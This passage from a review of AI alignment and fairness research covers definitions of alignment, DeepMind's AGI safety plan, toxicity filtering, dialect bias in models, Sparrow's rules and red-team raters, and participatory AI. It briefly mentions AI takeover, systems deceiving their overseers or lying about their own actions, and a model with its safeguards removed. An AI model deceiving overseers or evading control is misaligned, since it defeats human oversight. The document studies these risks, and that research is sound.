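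The definition covers a system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. Suppose a system buys apples for H because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts the system as aligned because it was trying to do what H wanted and was wrong about a fact. His stereotypical bad case in the AXRP interview is a system that wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips, while people want humanity to flourish. Such a system could work against people even if it understood them perfectly.

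Christiano deliberately leaves out the problem of working out what is right. He thinks the questions a broader definition would include are much less urgent and probably need totally different techniques. If he is right about the techniques, it makes sense to divide the work, because a philosopher may have little to add to research on whether a system hides its motives.

The argument about urgency is that a powerful system pursuing a goal nobody had given it, and that nobody could stop, would gravely threaten people whatever their values. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) write in the position paper *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that "almost no one wishes for an AI takeover". Choosing values fairly also achieves nothing unless someone can make a system act on them. Even if people behind a veil of ignorance agreed on an excellent principle for AI, a system that didn't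 follow its operator's instructions wouldn't follow that principle either.

This case is strong for systems that could escape human control, but weaker for systems that stay under control, because then it matters a great deal who H is. When a police force operates a surveillance system, H is the police, and solving intent alignment would make the system serve them more reliably. If companies learn to make powerful systems obey before anyone has settled whom the systems should obey, the owners will decide by default, and a government or company with such a system could be very hard to overrule. Technical researchers worry that people may get no second chance to correct a misaligned system, and the same worry can apply to a well-aligned system controlled by the wrong people.

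Christiano calls "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and he includes the work of clarifying it in the alignment problem. His narrow definition therefore covers only the part of the normative question that concerns one operator.

### What alignment researchers wrote about Gabriel's paper

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later joined DeepMind, reviewed Gabriel's paper soon after the January 2020 version appeared. In the Alignment Newsletter's *The normative questions we should be asking for AI*, he said he was excited to see more big-picture thought about alignment from DeepMind. He said that he and the newsletter focused on the technical problem partly because more people worked on it and partly because he thought it was more urgent. He acknowledged that this was controversial.

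A writer called MichaelA reviewed the paper at greater length on a forum for alignment researchers. He agreed with much of it but thought Gabriel ruled out the search for a true moral theory too quickly. Even if no existing theory captures the whole truth, he argued, people could still find a better one after long reflection, perhaps with help from advanced AI. Gabriel had also argued that someone who found the truth could not reliably persuade others of it. MichaelA replied that a society capable of such a discovery might be very different from the present one, and that people who still disagreed might be reasoning badly.

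Logically, MichaelA is right that Gabriel's claim was too certain. But somebody would have to judge whose reasoning was bad, and colonial officials believed that the people they ruled disagreed with them out of ignorance. In the passage MichaelA criticised, Gabriel warned that trying to encode the true morality in powerful technology could lead to domination. He cited Ricaurte, a writer on data and colonialism whom Mohamed and colleagues also used. MichaelA quotes the warning but does not discuss Ricaurte.

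MichaelA also doubted that people behind the veil of ignorance would give special priority to the worst-off. Money is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, so even someone who only wanted to maximise total welfare would often help the poor first. He thought he would choose roughly utilitarian rules himself, because he would lose too much under extreme priority for the worst-off if he turned out not to be one of them. The later DeepMind experiments, in which fairness mattered more than attitudes to risk, give some evidence against generalising from his preference. However, the harvesting task was a small game in which nobody stood to lose much by being generous.

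Some commenters on the review thought Gabriel had taken up the questions in the wrong order. One expected that the hardest part would be specifying or finding values at all, and so thought it premature to decide how to combine them. Another compared the paper to buying a pizza cutter for a pizza that might never arrive, since a disaster with advanced AI would leave no benefits to share. The comparison fits future systems better than those already in use, such as the health-care algorithm.

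Shah and these commenters were writing about Gabriel, but their priorities also bear on *Decolonial AI* (2020). Mohamed and colleagues did not say whether social or technical safety should come first when a laboratory has too few people to do both. A researcher who agrees with Shah about urgency could accept every example in *Decolonial AI* and still spend a year on technical work. To change her mind, Mohamed and colleagues would need to show that present harms deserve her time more than a less certain catastrophe does, or that her technical work already depends on a choice of values.

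### Whether method and values can be separated

Gabriel describes the normative and technical parts of alignment as interrelated. The introduction to his Future of Life Institute interview goes further and calls their connection "inseparable". One way to test these claims is to change the values an AI is meant to follow and see whether the technical method has to change too.

In the Lego task, if the designers wanted the blue block on top of the red one instead, they would face the same difficulty in writing a reward without loopholes, and the same techniques would help. In the rater example, a change of aim could require a different method. Suppose the company stopped trying to satisfy most people and wanted speakers of each language to get the answer that most of them preferred. A reward model that gives each answer one score, whoever is asking, could not represent this aim. The company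 would have to tell the model something about the user or train several models. So the usual method already includes a value judgment that one ranking of answers should serve everyone.

According to a summary by Shah in the Alignment Newsletter, the alignment writer Matthew Barnett argued that inner alignment also depends on human values. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective that its developers used in training, and a good technique for it should work for any objective. But training covers only some situations, and many objectives fit the same behaviour in those situations. Someone has to say which extension to new situations is correct, and Barnett argued that this depends on human values. Shah agreed that developers need some extra information, but he thought it might be enough to make the system corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct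 it. He said that whether this depends on human "values" depends on what the word means.

A household robot's developers might train it only in the homes of people who live alone, where it learns to obey the person in the room. If they then place it with an elderly woman and her son, who disagree about whether she should go out, the training data do not show whom it should obey. A corrigible robot would stop when told to, which avoids the worst outcomes, but the developers still have to decide whether it stops for the mother, the son or either of them. Shah's proposal therefore needs some information about values, though much less than a complete moral theory would.

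Other technical work hardly depends on values. A tool that detected when a system was lying about its own actions would be useful to a bank, to its loan applicants and to a regulator who distrusted both. "Inseparable" is therefore too strong. The evidence supports the more limited claim that methods for training a system to act on people's wishes contain assumptions about whose wishes count, while methods for checking a system contain fewer. Christiano's division of labour can work for research on checking, but engineers who develop training methods probably answer part of the normative question themselves, even if they mean to leave it to someone else.

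### Competing meanings in 2025 and 2026

LaCroix thinks the division into technical and normative parts misses some causes of misalignment, even when people study both parts. He borrows the principal-agent relation from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. Misalignment can arise because the agent has the wrong objective, because the principal cannot see or verify what the agent is doing, or because several principals have conflicting interests. On his account, choosing values and encoding them both concern the objective, so better values or code would not fix the problems that arise when a company keeps its system secret or excludes the people it affects from decisions.

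Predictive policing shows how these problems combine. The police want to reduce crime, but the system learns from arrest records, which reflect where officers have been more accurately than where crimes took place. Residents of heavily policed areas have the most reason to object but the least access to the system. LaCroix thinks the right question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what drawbacks, and that institutions have to keep answering it. His criticism applies to the two-part formula more than to Gabriel's own work, because Gabriel was looking for fair ways to choose values and did not assume that one correct set exists.

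LaCroix goes too far when he says that nobody can measure misalignment for sufficiently complex objectives, even in principle. He reasons that a good measure of the gap between a proxy and the true goal would already give engineers a better proxy. The study of the health-care algorithm did something close to this when it checked the scores against a count of patients' illnesses, which is also an imperfect measure of need but was good enough to help reduce the bias.

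Jha and colleagues sort the uses of "AI alignment" by what people want to align. Some researchers want a system to carry out tasks reliably. Others want to stop AI from creating or worsening harmful trends in society, and Jha and colleagues place decolonial forms of alignment in this group. A third group wants to prevent future systems from taking over. The phrase first appeared around 2016 in work on takeover, and academics and companies later gave it other meanings.

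Jha and colleagues argue that these aims can conflict. For example, a chatbot that invents fewer facts will spread less misinformation, which is good for society, but the same training might make a future system more capable and better at deceiving the people who oversee it. Jha and colleagues derive this possibility from each group's concerns and propose experiments to find out how often it happens. They also admit that some work, such as removing dangerous material from training data, serves every aim, so conflict in some cases does not rule out cooperation in others.

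Part of the disagreement is about facts. Jha and colleagues infer that researchers who give a takeover low priority must find it implausible, since almost everyone would oppose one. But someone can think a takeover possible and still believe her time is better spent on a data labeller's low pay, because that harm is certain and she can do something about it. Jha and colleagues also cite a 2025 study which found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly cite their own side. This separation exists within DeepMind too. When Weidinger and colleagues published a list of harms from language models, Shah's Alignment Newsletter noted that it did not cover alignment risks.

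Shah is the first author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), DeepMind's main statement of its technical plans. The paper covers harms severe enough to significantly damage humanity, and sorts the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Shah and his co-authors develop technical measures for the first two. They define misuse as a user deliberately causing harm with a system against the developer's intent, and misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm that the developer did not intend. They set aside mistakes, in which the system does not know it will cause harm, and structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations and systems, so no single developer could prevent them by fixing its own product.

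Most of the cases in *Decolonial AI* fall outside this plan. Many are not severe enough, and the unequal influence of countries over AI rules would be a structural risk, which the plan sets aside. The plan's definitions exclude other cases however severe they are. For example, if a developer sells a surveillance tool to a police force and the police use it as agreed, there is no misuse or misalignment under these definitions because nobody has acted against the developer's intent. Leaving a risk out of one paper does not mean denying it, and a technical team can reasonably work on what it knows how to fix. But the plan uses the developer's intent as its standard throughout, and Mohamed and colleagues had already asked who gave developers the power to set that standard.

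In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said that good outcomes require better governance as well as technical work. He expects that AI systems able to speed up capabilities research could also speed up safety research, but he is much less sure that they would do the same for governance. Working on that problem would be one of his top two choices if he had to change careers. This gives institutions a larger place than his newsletter did in 2020, although better governance could mean supervising AI companies competently without giving the people their products affect any say.

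Shah also described why it is hard to change a model like Gemini, Google's main AI system. A single set of weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, including speed, safety and the ability to speak several languages. A change meant to improve one can unexpectedly damage others, which makes it difficult to serve people who want different things from the same model. Before each launch, DeepMind tests whether the model will help someone write a suicide note or incite violence, and it does not launch if the results are bad enough. To score the incitement test, someone has to decide which words count as incitement, and the same sentence can be a threat in one country and an ordinary political slogan in another.

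## Language models and the people they harm, 2021 to 2022

A test for incitement or abuse can harm people if it classifies their ordinary speech as a threat. In 2021 and 2022, DeepMind researchers studied this problem and other ways AI systems fail people who had no part in designing them. Mohamed, Isaac and Gabriel each co-wrote some of this work.

### People whose group nobody recorded

The researchers who found the bias in the American health-care algorithm could compare Black and White patients because the hospital had recorded their race. In *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021) asked what to do when no such record exists. They wrote about queer people, whose sexual or gender identity differs from the norm. All four authors, including Mohamed, worked at DeepMind.

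Many fairness studies use a measure called demographic parity, under which a system should give favourable decisions to the same share of people in each group. Let D = 1 stand for a favourable decision and let A be the person's group:

P(D = 1 | A = queer) = P(D = 1 | A = not queer)

Suppose a hiring program invites 300 of 1,000 applicants to an interview, and 100 of the applicants are queer, but the company doesn't know which ones. The program could have invited all 100 queer applicants or none of them, and the company's records would look the same, so nobody can tell from the records whether the program shuts queer applicants out.

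Asking applicants whether they are queer may still leave the company unsure how often the program invites queer applicants. If 20 of the 100 queer applicants tell the company that they are queer, and the program invited 8 of those 20, the rate for all 100 could still be anywhere from 8% to 88%. Tomasev and colleagues note that voluntarily disclosed data may cover only a fraction of the community and give a biased estimate. Applicants who feel safe telling an employer may well differ from those who do not.

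The data are missing partly because some organisations never thought to ask, while others may not ask because of privacy law or because a leaked answer could endanger someone. Tomasev and colleagues also argue that sexual orientation and gender identity can change over time and across social settings, so some characteristics may be impossible to measure even with a better questionnaire.

A company could use a program to guess people's sexual orientation. In 2017, researchers at Stanford trained one on 35,326 facial images and reported that it did so with high accuracy. Critics found serious flaws in the study, but Tomasev and colleagues think accurate programs of this kind are plausible in the near future, especially if they use records of what people do online. An accurate program would be more dangerous than a flawed one, because a government that punishes homosexuality could run it on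 photographs from a protest or a nightclub, and the people it exposed could lose their jobs, freedom or lives. Programs built with good intentions also carry this risk. Some researchers have tried to identify LGBTQ+ patients from clinical notes to check the quality of their care, which could expose patients who had never told a doctor.

A fairness test that relies on guesses about who is queer can also miss much of a real gap. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants are queer and that the program guesses correctly for 90% of the people in each group. It labels 45 queer applicants correctly and 95 others wrongly, so about two thirds of the people it labels queer are not. If the hiring program invites 10% of queer applicants and 30% of the others, it invites about 24% of the people labelled queer and about 30% of the rest. The test then shows a gap of about six percentage points, when the real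 gap is 20. A statistician could correct for this if she knew how often the guesses were wrong, but finding that out requires the records that the company lacks.

Tomasev and colleagues discuss methods that don't need group labels. One limits how high the average error can be for any sufficiently large group, whoever belongs to it. For example, a developer could train a model to make fewer mistakes about the tenth of people it serves worst. This would help queer people only if they were in that tenth, and the developer still couldn't check whether they were. Another approach is to treat similar people similarly, but someone has to decide what makes two people similar, and a good measure would probably need many indirect clues about their lives. They present these methods as directions for research and want queer people to take part in that research.

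They also warn against treating queer people as one group. A medical research team built a model to find patients who might benefit from drugs that prevent HIV infection. On its validation data, the model found 46.4% of the men it should have found and none of the women. The team noticed because medical records include sex. Published health data often leave out sexual orientation, gender identity and HIV status to protect patients, which makes such failures harder to see.

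One of the researchers' examples is an existing toxicity detector that, according to one study, routinely rated drag queens as about as offensive as white supremacists. Drag queens often insult each other in fun, and this mock rudeness helps queer people cope with real hostility. The detector also gave high toxicity scores to the words "gay", "queer" and "lesbian". An engineer can test for this fault by changing the words in a sentence, without knowing the writer's identity.

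### Twenty-one risks

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, listed 21 risks from such models. Gabriel and Isaac were among the 23 authors. They gathered the risks from research on AI ethics and safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies, as well as from civil society groups and news reports, and sorted them into six areas:

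| Risk area | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces unjust or abusive patterns in its training text | It defines a family as a married man and woman with children |
| Information hazards | The model reveals or infers private or dangerous facts | It gives out someone's home address |
| Misinformation | The model rates false or poor statements as likely | It gives bad medical advice |
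| Malicious uses | People use the model to cause harm | A criminal writes personalised scams |
| Human-computer interaction | People converse with the model and misjudge it | A user trusts a chatbot with a secret |
| Automation, access and environment | The benefits and costs of widely used products fall unevenly | Some workers' jobs get worse |

In the first area, a model can cause harm by accurately predicting what people write, as its developers trained it to do. People write many unjust things, so a more accurate model may be no less harmful. Mohamed and colleagues had already made this point about specifications in general.

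Weidinger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm means that people unfairly lose out on resources or opportunities, as when a careers program recommends lower-paid jobs to women. Representational harm means that a system demeans or misrepresents a group, even if nobody loses a job or a loan. In tests, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-3 compared "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases.

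They also consider people whose languages are scarce in the training text. More than 80 million people speak Javanese, but nobody had made a systematic effort to create labelled training data for it. One reason is that companies have less incentive to serve people who can also manage in English. Within a single language, a model may work worse for people with a particular dialect, class or level of education. In many countries, anti-discrimination law does not cover class or education, so people disadvantaged on those grounds may have no legal remedy.

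Some of this harm is hard to see because users adapt to the machine. People in India who normally mix languages, partly to express emotion, may stick to whichever one works best with a voice assistant. A company that only checked whether they got an answer would find no problem. Researchers should therefore ask people how they change what they say to get a useful answer.

Weidinger and colleagues took ideas as well as vocabulary from critical scholarship. They drew on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw for the point that disadvantages can compound, for example when someone belongs to both a marginalised gender and a marginalised religion. They used Michel Foucault's work to explain how a category harms the people who do not fit it, and Donna Haraway's phrase "frozen moments" to describe a model that preserves the norms of the year its developers collected the text. They also accepted that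 a research team cannot know every local stereotype, and that it may learn of some only through long fieldwork or from the people they hurt.

The paper cites *Decolonial AI* in support of dialogue with affected communities, but it covers only the harm from operating language models. It therefore excludes the working conditions of data labellers, whom Mohamed and colleagues had included among their five sites of coloniality. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their list of risks as part of a larger programme. Still, a company that used the list to find everyone its products harmed would miss some of its suppliers' workers. The list also excludes risks that depend on abilities several years away, which explains why alignment researchers found little in it about their concerns.

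### Removing toxic text

Weidinger and colleagues warned that efforts to reduce toxic speech could make models work worse for some groups. Their colleagues Welbl, Glaese and others had just measured this effect in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a large collection of English web text, then tried to make it less toxic, meaning less likely to produce rude or disrespectful language that would drive someone out of a discussion.

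The researchers tried three methods. The first removed documents from the training text if their toxicity score was above a chosen limit. The scores came from Perspective API, a program widely used to moderate online comments. With the strictest limit, 0.05, 22% of the documents remained. The second method filtered the output. The model wrote up to four continuations of a text, and a separate classifier picked the first one it scored as safe, or the least toxic if none qualified. The third method steered the model's internal calculations towards less toxic words as it wrote.

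To test the results, Welbl and colleagues gave the models the beginnings of sentences, called prompts, and collected 25 continuations of each. They counted how often at least one of the 25 had a Perspective score above 0.5:

| Method | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest filter on training text | 41% | 17% |
| Filter on output | 31% | 5% |
| Steering | 76% | 25% |
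| All three | 8% | 1% |

The scores that made the problem look nearly solved came from a program, Perspective, so Welbl and colleagues also had 49 people rate 300 samples from each version of the model, with at least three raters per sample. The raters agreed that the methods had reduced toxicity. But after strong detoxification, they found that most of the texts Perspective still scored as likely to be toxic were harmless. Of the continuations that scored above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further would to some extent have trained the model not to mention gay people.

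Google hired the raters as contractors through its labelling service, and their instructions did not prompt them to consider a writer's race or dialect. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that some raters may not have known that African Americans reclaim offensive words and use them safely among themselves, but argue that a language model has no identity and so should not use reclaimed words anyway. This is a fair defence of how the raters judged the model's output, but it does not apply to the training filter, which also removed documents that people had written.

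### The cost in words

To measure what the model lost, Welbl and colleagues used a standard quantity called the loss. It is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next in a text. For a text of n words, where p is the probability that the model gave to each word in turn:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

The strictest training filter raised the loss by 0.17 on the documents least likely to be toxic. Since e^−0.17 is about 0.84, the filtered model gave a typical token (a word or part of a word) about 16% less probability than the unfiltered model did. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered one less than a third of its size.

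Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others, introducing a bias that the model did not have before. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, its loss rose for both, but more for the sentences about women. The original model was also better at predicting sentences about Hispanic Americans than sentences about European Americans, with losses of 3.46 and 3.68, but filtering increased its loss more for Hispanic Americans than for any other ethnic group in the test.

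African American English, which linguists also call African American Vernacular English or African American Language, has its own consistent grammar. It made up only about 0.07% of the documents in the training collection. The original model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in this dialect and 4.77 on tweets in the English more typical of White Americans, so it gave a typical word in the first group less than half the probability of one in the second. Filtering widened this gap, making an existing bias worse. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports similar tests on tweets in African American English and on tweets that mentioned minority identities, and Welbl and colleagues describe its results as consistent with theirs.

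The loss can also make a biased model look fair. Suppose a filter rejects 99 of every 100 texts a model generates about actresses and accepts everything else. A 100-word text about an actress becomes at most 100 times less likely, but the loss averages this change over all 100 words, so it rises by no more than ln(100)/100, or about 0.05. The loss would hardly change even though almost no texts about actresses would remain. Welbl and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that a large gap in loss is evidence of bias, but a small gap does not show that a model is fair.

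### How protection turns into harm

Bias in automated moderation begins with the people who label examples of abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on automated moderation, describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, who found that African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect, so some of the supposed toxicity came from how annotators read the tweets. Classifiers also mistake harmless uses of identity words such as "gay" for abuse.

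When a company uses the classifier to clean a language model's training text, these mistakes remove harmless writing by and about the groups that abusers target most. The model then has fewer examples of how these groups speak and what people say about them, so it works less well for the people the filtering was supposed to help. Toxicity scores are a proxy for harm, as spending was a proxy for medical need in the health-care algorithm, and the errors of both proxies follow a long-standing inequality.

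But the filtering that made the model worse at predicting African American English would also have exposed speakers of the dialect to less abuse. In a smaller test, people rated the model's continuations of tweets, with 100 samples for each version of the model and each dialect. With the strictest training filter, the average toxicity of the continuations, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for tweets in African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for the other tweets.

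Even after filtering, Perspective flagged a toxic continuation for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of the others, whereas the human raters saw similar levels in both. A company that trusted the program would conclude that it needed to filter the dialect more heavily, which would remove still more of it. A well-meaning safety team could do this and see steady progress in its own statistics.

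Welbl and colleagues think less biased classifiers might avoid the trade-off. They studied a small English-language research model and measured its predictions, not its effects on users. Their results show that filtering damages a model's coverage unequally, but how much this would matter to a student or job applicant depends on the product.

### Sparrow's rules and the people who judged them

A single toxicity score combines threats, insults and harmless words that happen to appear near them. DeepMind tried a more exact approach with Sparrow, a chatbot that answered questions with the help of Google searches. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers divided good behaviour into 23 short rules. For example, Sparrow was not to make threats, use stereotypes, offer financial advice or claim to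 have feelings.

The researchers drew most of the rules about harm from existing literature, especially the list of 21 risks, because their model misbehaved too rarely to provide enough examples. They based the rule about microaggressions, or subtle expressions of bias, on an academic study and the one about conspiracy theories on a Wikipedia article. A lawyer at the company helped word the rules on legal, medical and financial advice. The paper credits Weidinger, Isaac, Gabriel and three colleagues with the sociotechnical work, including the choice of rules.

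Two years earlier, Isaac and his co-authors had asked who had the power to put values into AI systems. Isaac was now one of the people with that power over Sparrow. Glaese and colleagues wrote that the same method could enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones, and that affected people might need to share control over the rules and be able to see them. They used their own rules to test the method and said these needed substantial expansion before real use. DeepMind researchers later asked communities for rules, but nobody outside the company had a vote on Sparrow's.

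Outside raters judged whether Sparrow followed its rules. They all lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. 81% were White, about 4% described themselves as African, Black British or African American, and 84% were heterosexual. DeepMind's policy was to pay at least a living wage, and raters could skip upsetting tasks without penalty, so they were much better off than the worst-treated labellers described in *Decolonial AI*.

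The identity of Sparrow's raters matters most for the subtler rules. Raters often disagreed about whether a statement was a microaggression, and the targets of such remarks may notice things that others miss. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that annotators who held more racist beliefs tended to overlook toxicity in anti-Black language and to see it in African American English. Nothing suggests that Sparrow's raters held such beliefs, but they could apply a rule only to the harms they noticed.

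### Turning rules into rewards

In one task, a rater saw a single rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then judged whether Sparrow had done so. The researchers collected 14,576 of these conversations and used the ratings to train a rule model, which estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a conversation. In another task, raters chose the best of several replies, and the researchers used these choices to train standard reward models, which can erase minority views. They then trained Sparrow to produce replies that scored well on both preferences and rules.

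Specific rules, such as one against giving legal advice, had an advantage over a general ban on harm because people agreed more about whether a chatbot had broken them. When the researchers had people rate the same conversations both ways, agreement was 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general one, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

In its best version, Sparrow also drafted eight replies to each message and sent the one with the highest combined score. Let q be the preference score, on a scale from 0 to 1 where an average reply gets 0.5, and let f be the estimated probability that the reply follows each of n rules:

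score = q × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

The small exponent makes the formula more lenient than it looks. Suppose a reply certainly follows 22 of 23 rules but has only a 1% chance of following the last. The rule part of its score is 0.01^(1/23), or about 0.82. If raters would like the reply fairly well, with a q of 0.7, its total is 0.57, which is higher than the total for a reply of average appeal that breaks no rules. A pleasing answer can therefore make up for a broken rule. The formula also gives a rule against threats the same weight as any other, although the researchers note that developers could change the weights later.

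Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, much less often than with earlier versions. Raters also preferred its replies to those of the untrained model. When Sparrow supported an answer with evidence from the web, raters found the answer plausible and the evidence sufficient 78% of the time, though such an answer could still be false.

Training helped on average, but not with the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions and insults, or with those on medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. Sparrow could find web pages that supported a stereotype, and many people who chose the best replies had never seen the rules. The researchers had also collected less data on upsetting subjects to spare the raters. They gathered 4,302 ratings for the rule about claiming feelings or opinions, but only 546 for stereotypes and 515 for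 microaggressions. It was right to protect the raters, but if this explanation is correct, doing so left people who face stereotypes less protected.

### Whether the rules made Sparrow fairer

A chatbot can follow every rule in every conversation and still be biased overall. Glaese and colleagues give the example of a system that never says women make bad scientists but rarely mentions a woman when asked about notable scientists. They call this a distributional harm because it appears only when someone looks at many answers together.

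They tested for it with questions that invite a stereotype. One asks who "she" is in a sentence about a mechanic telling a customer that she had fixed the car. Let S be the number of answers that fit the stereotype and C the number that go against it. The bias score is:

s = 2 × S / (S + C) − 1

A score of 0 means an even balance and 1 means every answer fits the stereotype. On one set of questions about gender and occupations, the score rose from 0.06 before training to 0.10 after. On a harder set of these questions, the model was about 36 percentage points more accurate when the right answer fitted the stereotype, and training made no real difference.

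A third set included questions that nobody could answer from the information given, so the right reply was "I don't know." The researchers multiplied s by the share of these questions on which the model gave another answer. Average bias doubled from 0.05 to 0.10 and rose in 10 of 11 categories, with larger effects for disability, age and physical appearance.

The score can rise without any change in the model's underlying leanings. Suppose the model faces 100 such questions and abstains on 90. Of its 10 guesses, 7.5 on average fit the stereotype, so s is 0.5 and the final score is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If it abstains on only 80 questions and guesses in the same proportions, the score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Glaese and colleagues found evidence that much of the increase came from the trained model abstaining less often. Training on human preferences could explain this, because people tend to like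 a chatbot that gives them an answer.

On this evidence, following the rules did not make Sparrow fairer, and the training as a whole made it somewhat less fair. This does not show that the rules caused the bias, because the trained model differed from the original in several ways, and the preference scores are at least as likely a cause. However, giving Sparrow evidence from the web improved its accuracy on a large set of trivia questions for every demographic group that the questions were about. A developer who reported only the 8% figure would have correctly told the public that the system had become safer, but would have left out that it had become more likely to guess along stereotyped lines.

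### Dialect bias in 2025 and 2026

Sparrow and the model that Welbl and colleagues filtered are now old systems, and developers have since put much more work into safety training, but bias against African American English has persisted in classifiers and models tested more recently. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested a widely used toxicity classifier and found that it scored text in the dialect as 1.8 times more toxic on average than text in Standard American English. On its "identity hate" scale, the ratio was 8.8. Ghimire points out that posts are removed only after a person chooses a cut-off score, a decision that looks neutral but turns the bias into discrimination.

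Reward models, which developers use to train chatbots, have a similar fault. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 of them on the same choices between answers in two versions of English. On average, they predicted people's preferences about four percentage points less accurately when the text was in African American Language, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. The difference is modest in a single comparison, but developers use these models to score answers throughout training. The filtering problem also remains. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, and that filters remove it disproportionately.

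Safety training may have hidden some of the bias without removing it. As *Dialect vs Demographics* recounts, Hofmann and colleagues found that models described African Americans in fairly positive terms when a prompt mentioned race. When only dialect hinted at the speaker's race, the same models made negative judgements, which a test that mentioned race explicitly would have missed. The contrast was greatest in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4.

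In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally and Smerdon (2026) had models associate stereotypical traits with tweets that had the same meaning in two dialects. Dialect bias grew when the models saw both tweets together and grew again when the prompt named the dialects, even in models with safety training. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are biased only when nobody mentions race, though naming a dialect is not quite the same as naming a race. The finding also matters in practice, because an employer who uses a model to compare two applicants' letters would be giving it this kind of task.

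The problem extends beyond American models. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models from several parts of the world. Nine showed raised negative associations with speakers of African American English when the prompt described a neighbour, and all ten did when it described a roommate. The paper suggests that the cause is web text, which all such models learn from. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

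*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with a version that had its safeguards removed. Given questions in African American English, the version without safeguards was almost as accurate but wrote more simply, with readability scores 11% higher. The paper concludes that safeguards may limit a model's tendency to simplify its explanations for speakers of the dialect. The evidence is weaker if the altered version writes more simply for everyone, but it is still a reason not to assume that every safety measure has the effect that Welbl and colleagues found in 2021.

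Researchers can also reduce the bias directly. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models tended to continue text in Standard American English even when the preceding text was in African American English. Adjusting the models' internal calculations as they wrote made them match the dialect better, without further training and with little damage to their standard English. This is an improvement if speakers of the dialect want a chatbot to write as they do, but they may not, particularly if it does so badly. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared three models' use of the dialect with interviews and tweets by native speakers, and found that the models reproduced stereotypes about African Americans. A developer who measured only how closely the output matched the dialect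 could count stereotyped output as a success.

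## Participation, community norms and safety evaluation, 2022 to 2024

Researchers use "participation" to mean involving affected people in the design, testing or governance of an AI system. For example, a developer who wants to know whether speakers of African American English would like a chatbot to write in their dialect has to ask them. *Decolonial AI* had recommended something similar, called reverse tutelage, but gave few details. From 2022, DeepMind researchers tried to work out methods that a company could use.

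### Who gains from participation

In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues asked what participation in AI is for and who benefits from it. Abeba Birhane did the work as an intern at DeepMind. Her co-authors included Mohamed and Gabriel, so the paper brought together people who had written the two 2020 papers.

The researchers had historical reasons to be cautious about participation. In the 1970s and 1980s, Scandinavian researchers wanted workers to have more control over their wages and tasks, and helped unions negotiate over new technology. Large American companies took up participatory design in the same decades because products improved and costs fell when office workers helped design them, whether or not the workers benefited. Participation, which decolonial writers recommend as a remedy, had also served colonial rule. In the 1920s, British officials in tropical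 Africa governed through local chiefs, whose involvement made colonial orders look legitimate.

In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, who wrote about city planning, ranked kinds of participation on a ladder, from those that exploit people to those that give them power. Birhane and colleagues quote her view that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless." Such participation lets the powerful claim that they considered every side while only some sides benefit.

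AI research already involves huge numbers of people in a loose sense. The team behind ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, had more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries check about 14 million images. These workers had no say in what the collection was for. People whose social media posts end up in training data may not know they have contributed. Birhane and colleagues do not count this as participation, because they think people have to know they are participating.

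"Power to the People? Opportunities and Challenges for Participatory AI" (2022) suggests judging a participatory project by its reciprocity, reflexivity, empowerment and duration. A reciprocal project gives participants a fair return for what they contribute. A reflexive one lets them criticise its assumptions, and an empowering one lets them change the result. Duration matters because a one-afternoon workshop gives people little time to learn about a system or influence it.

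### African translation and Māori speech

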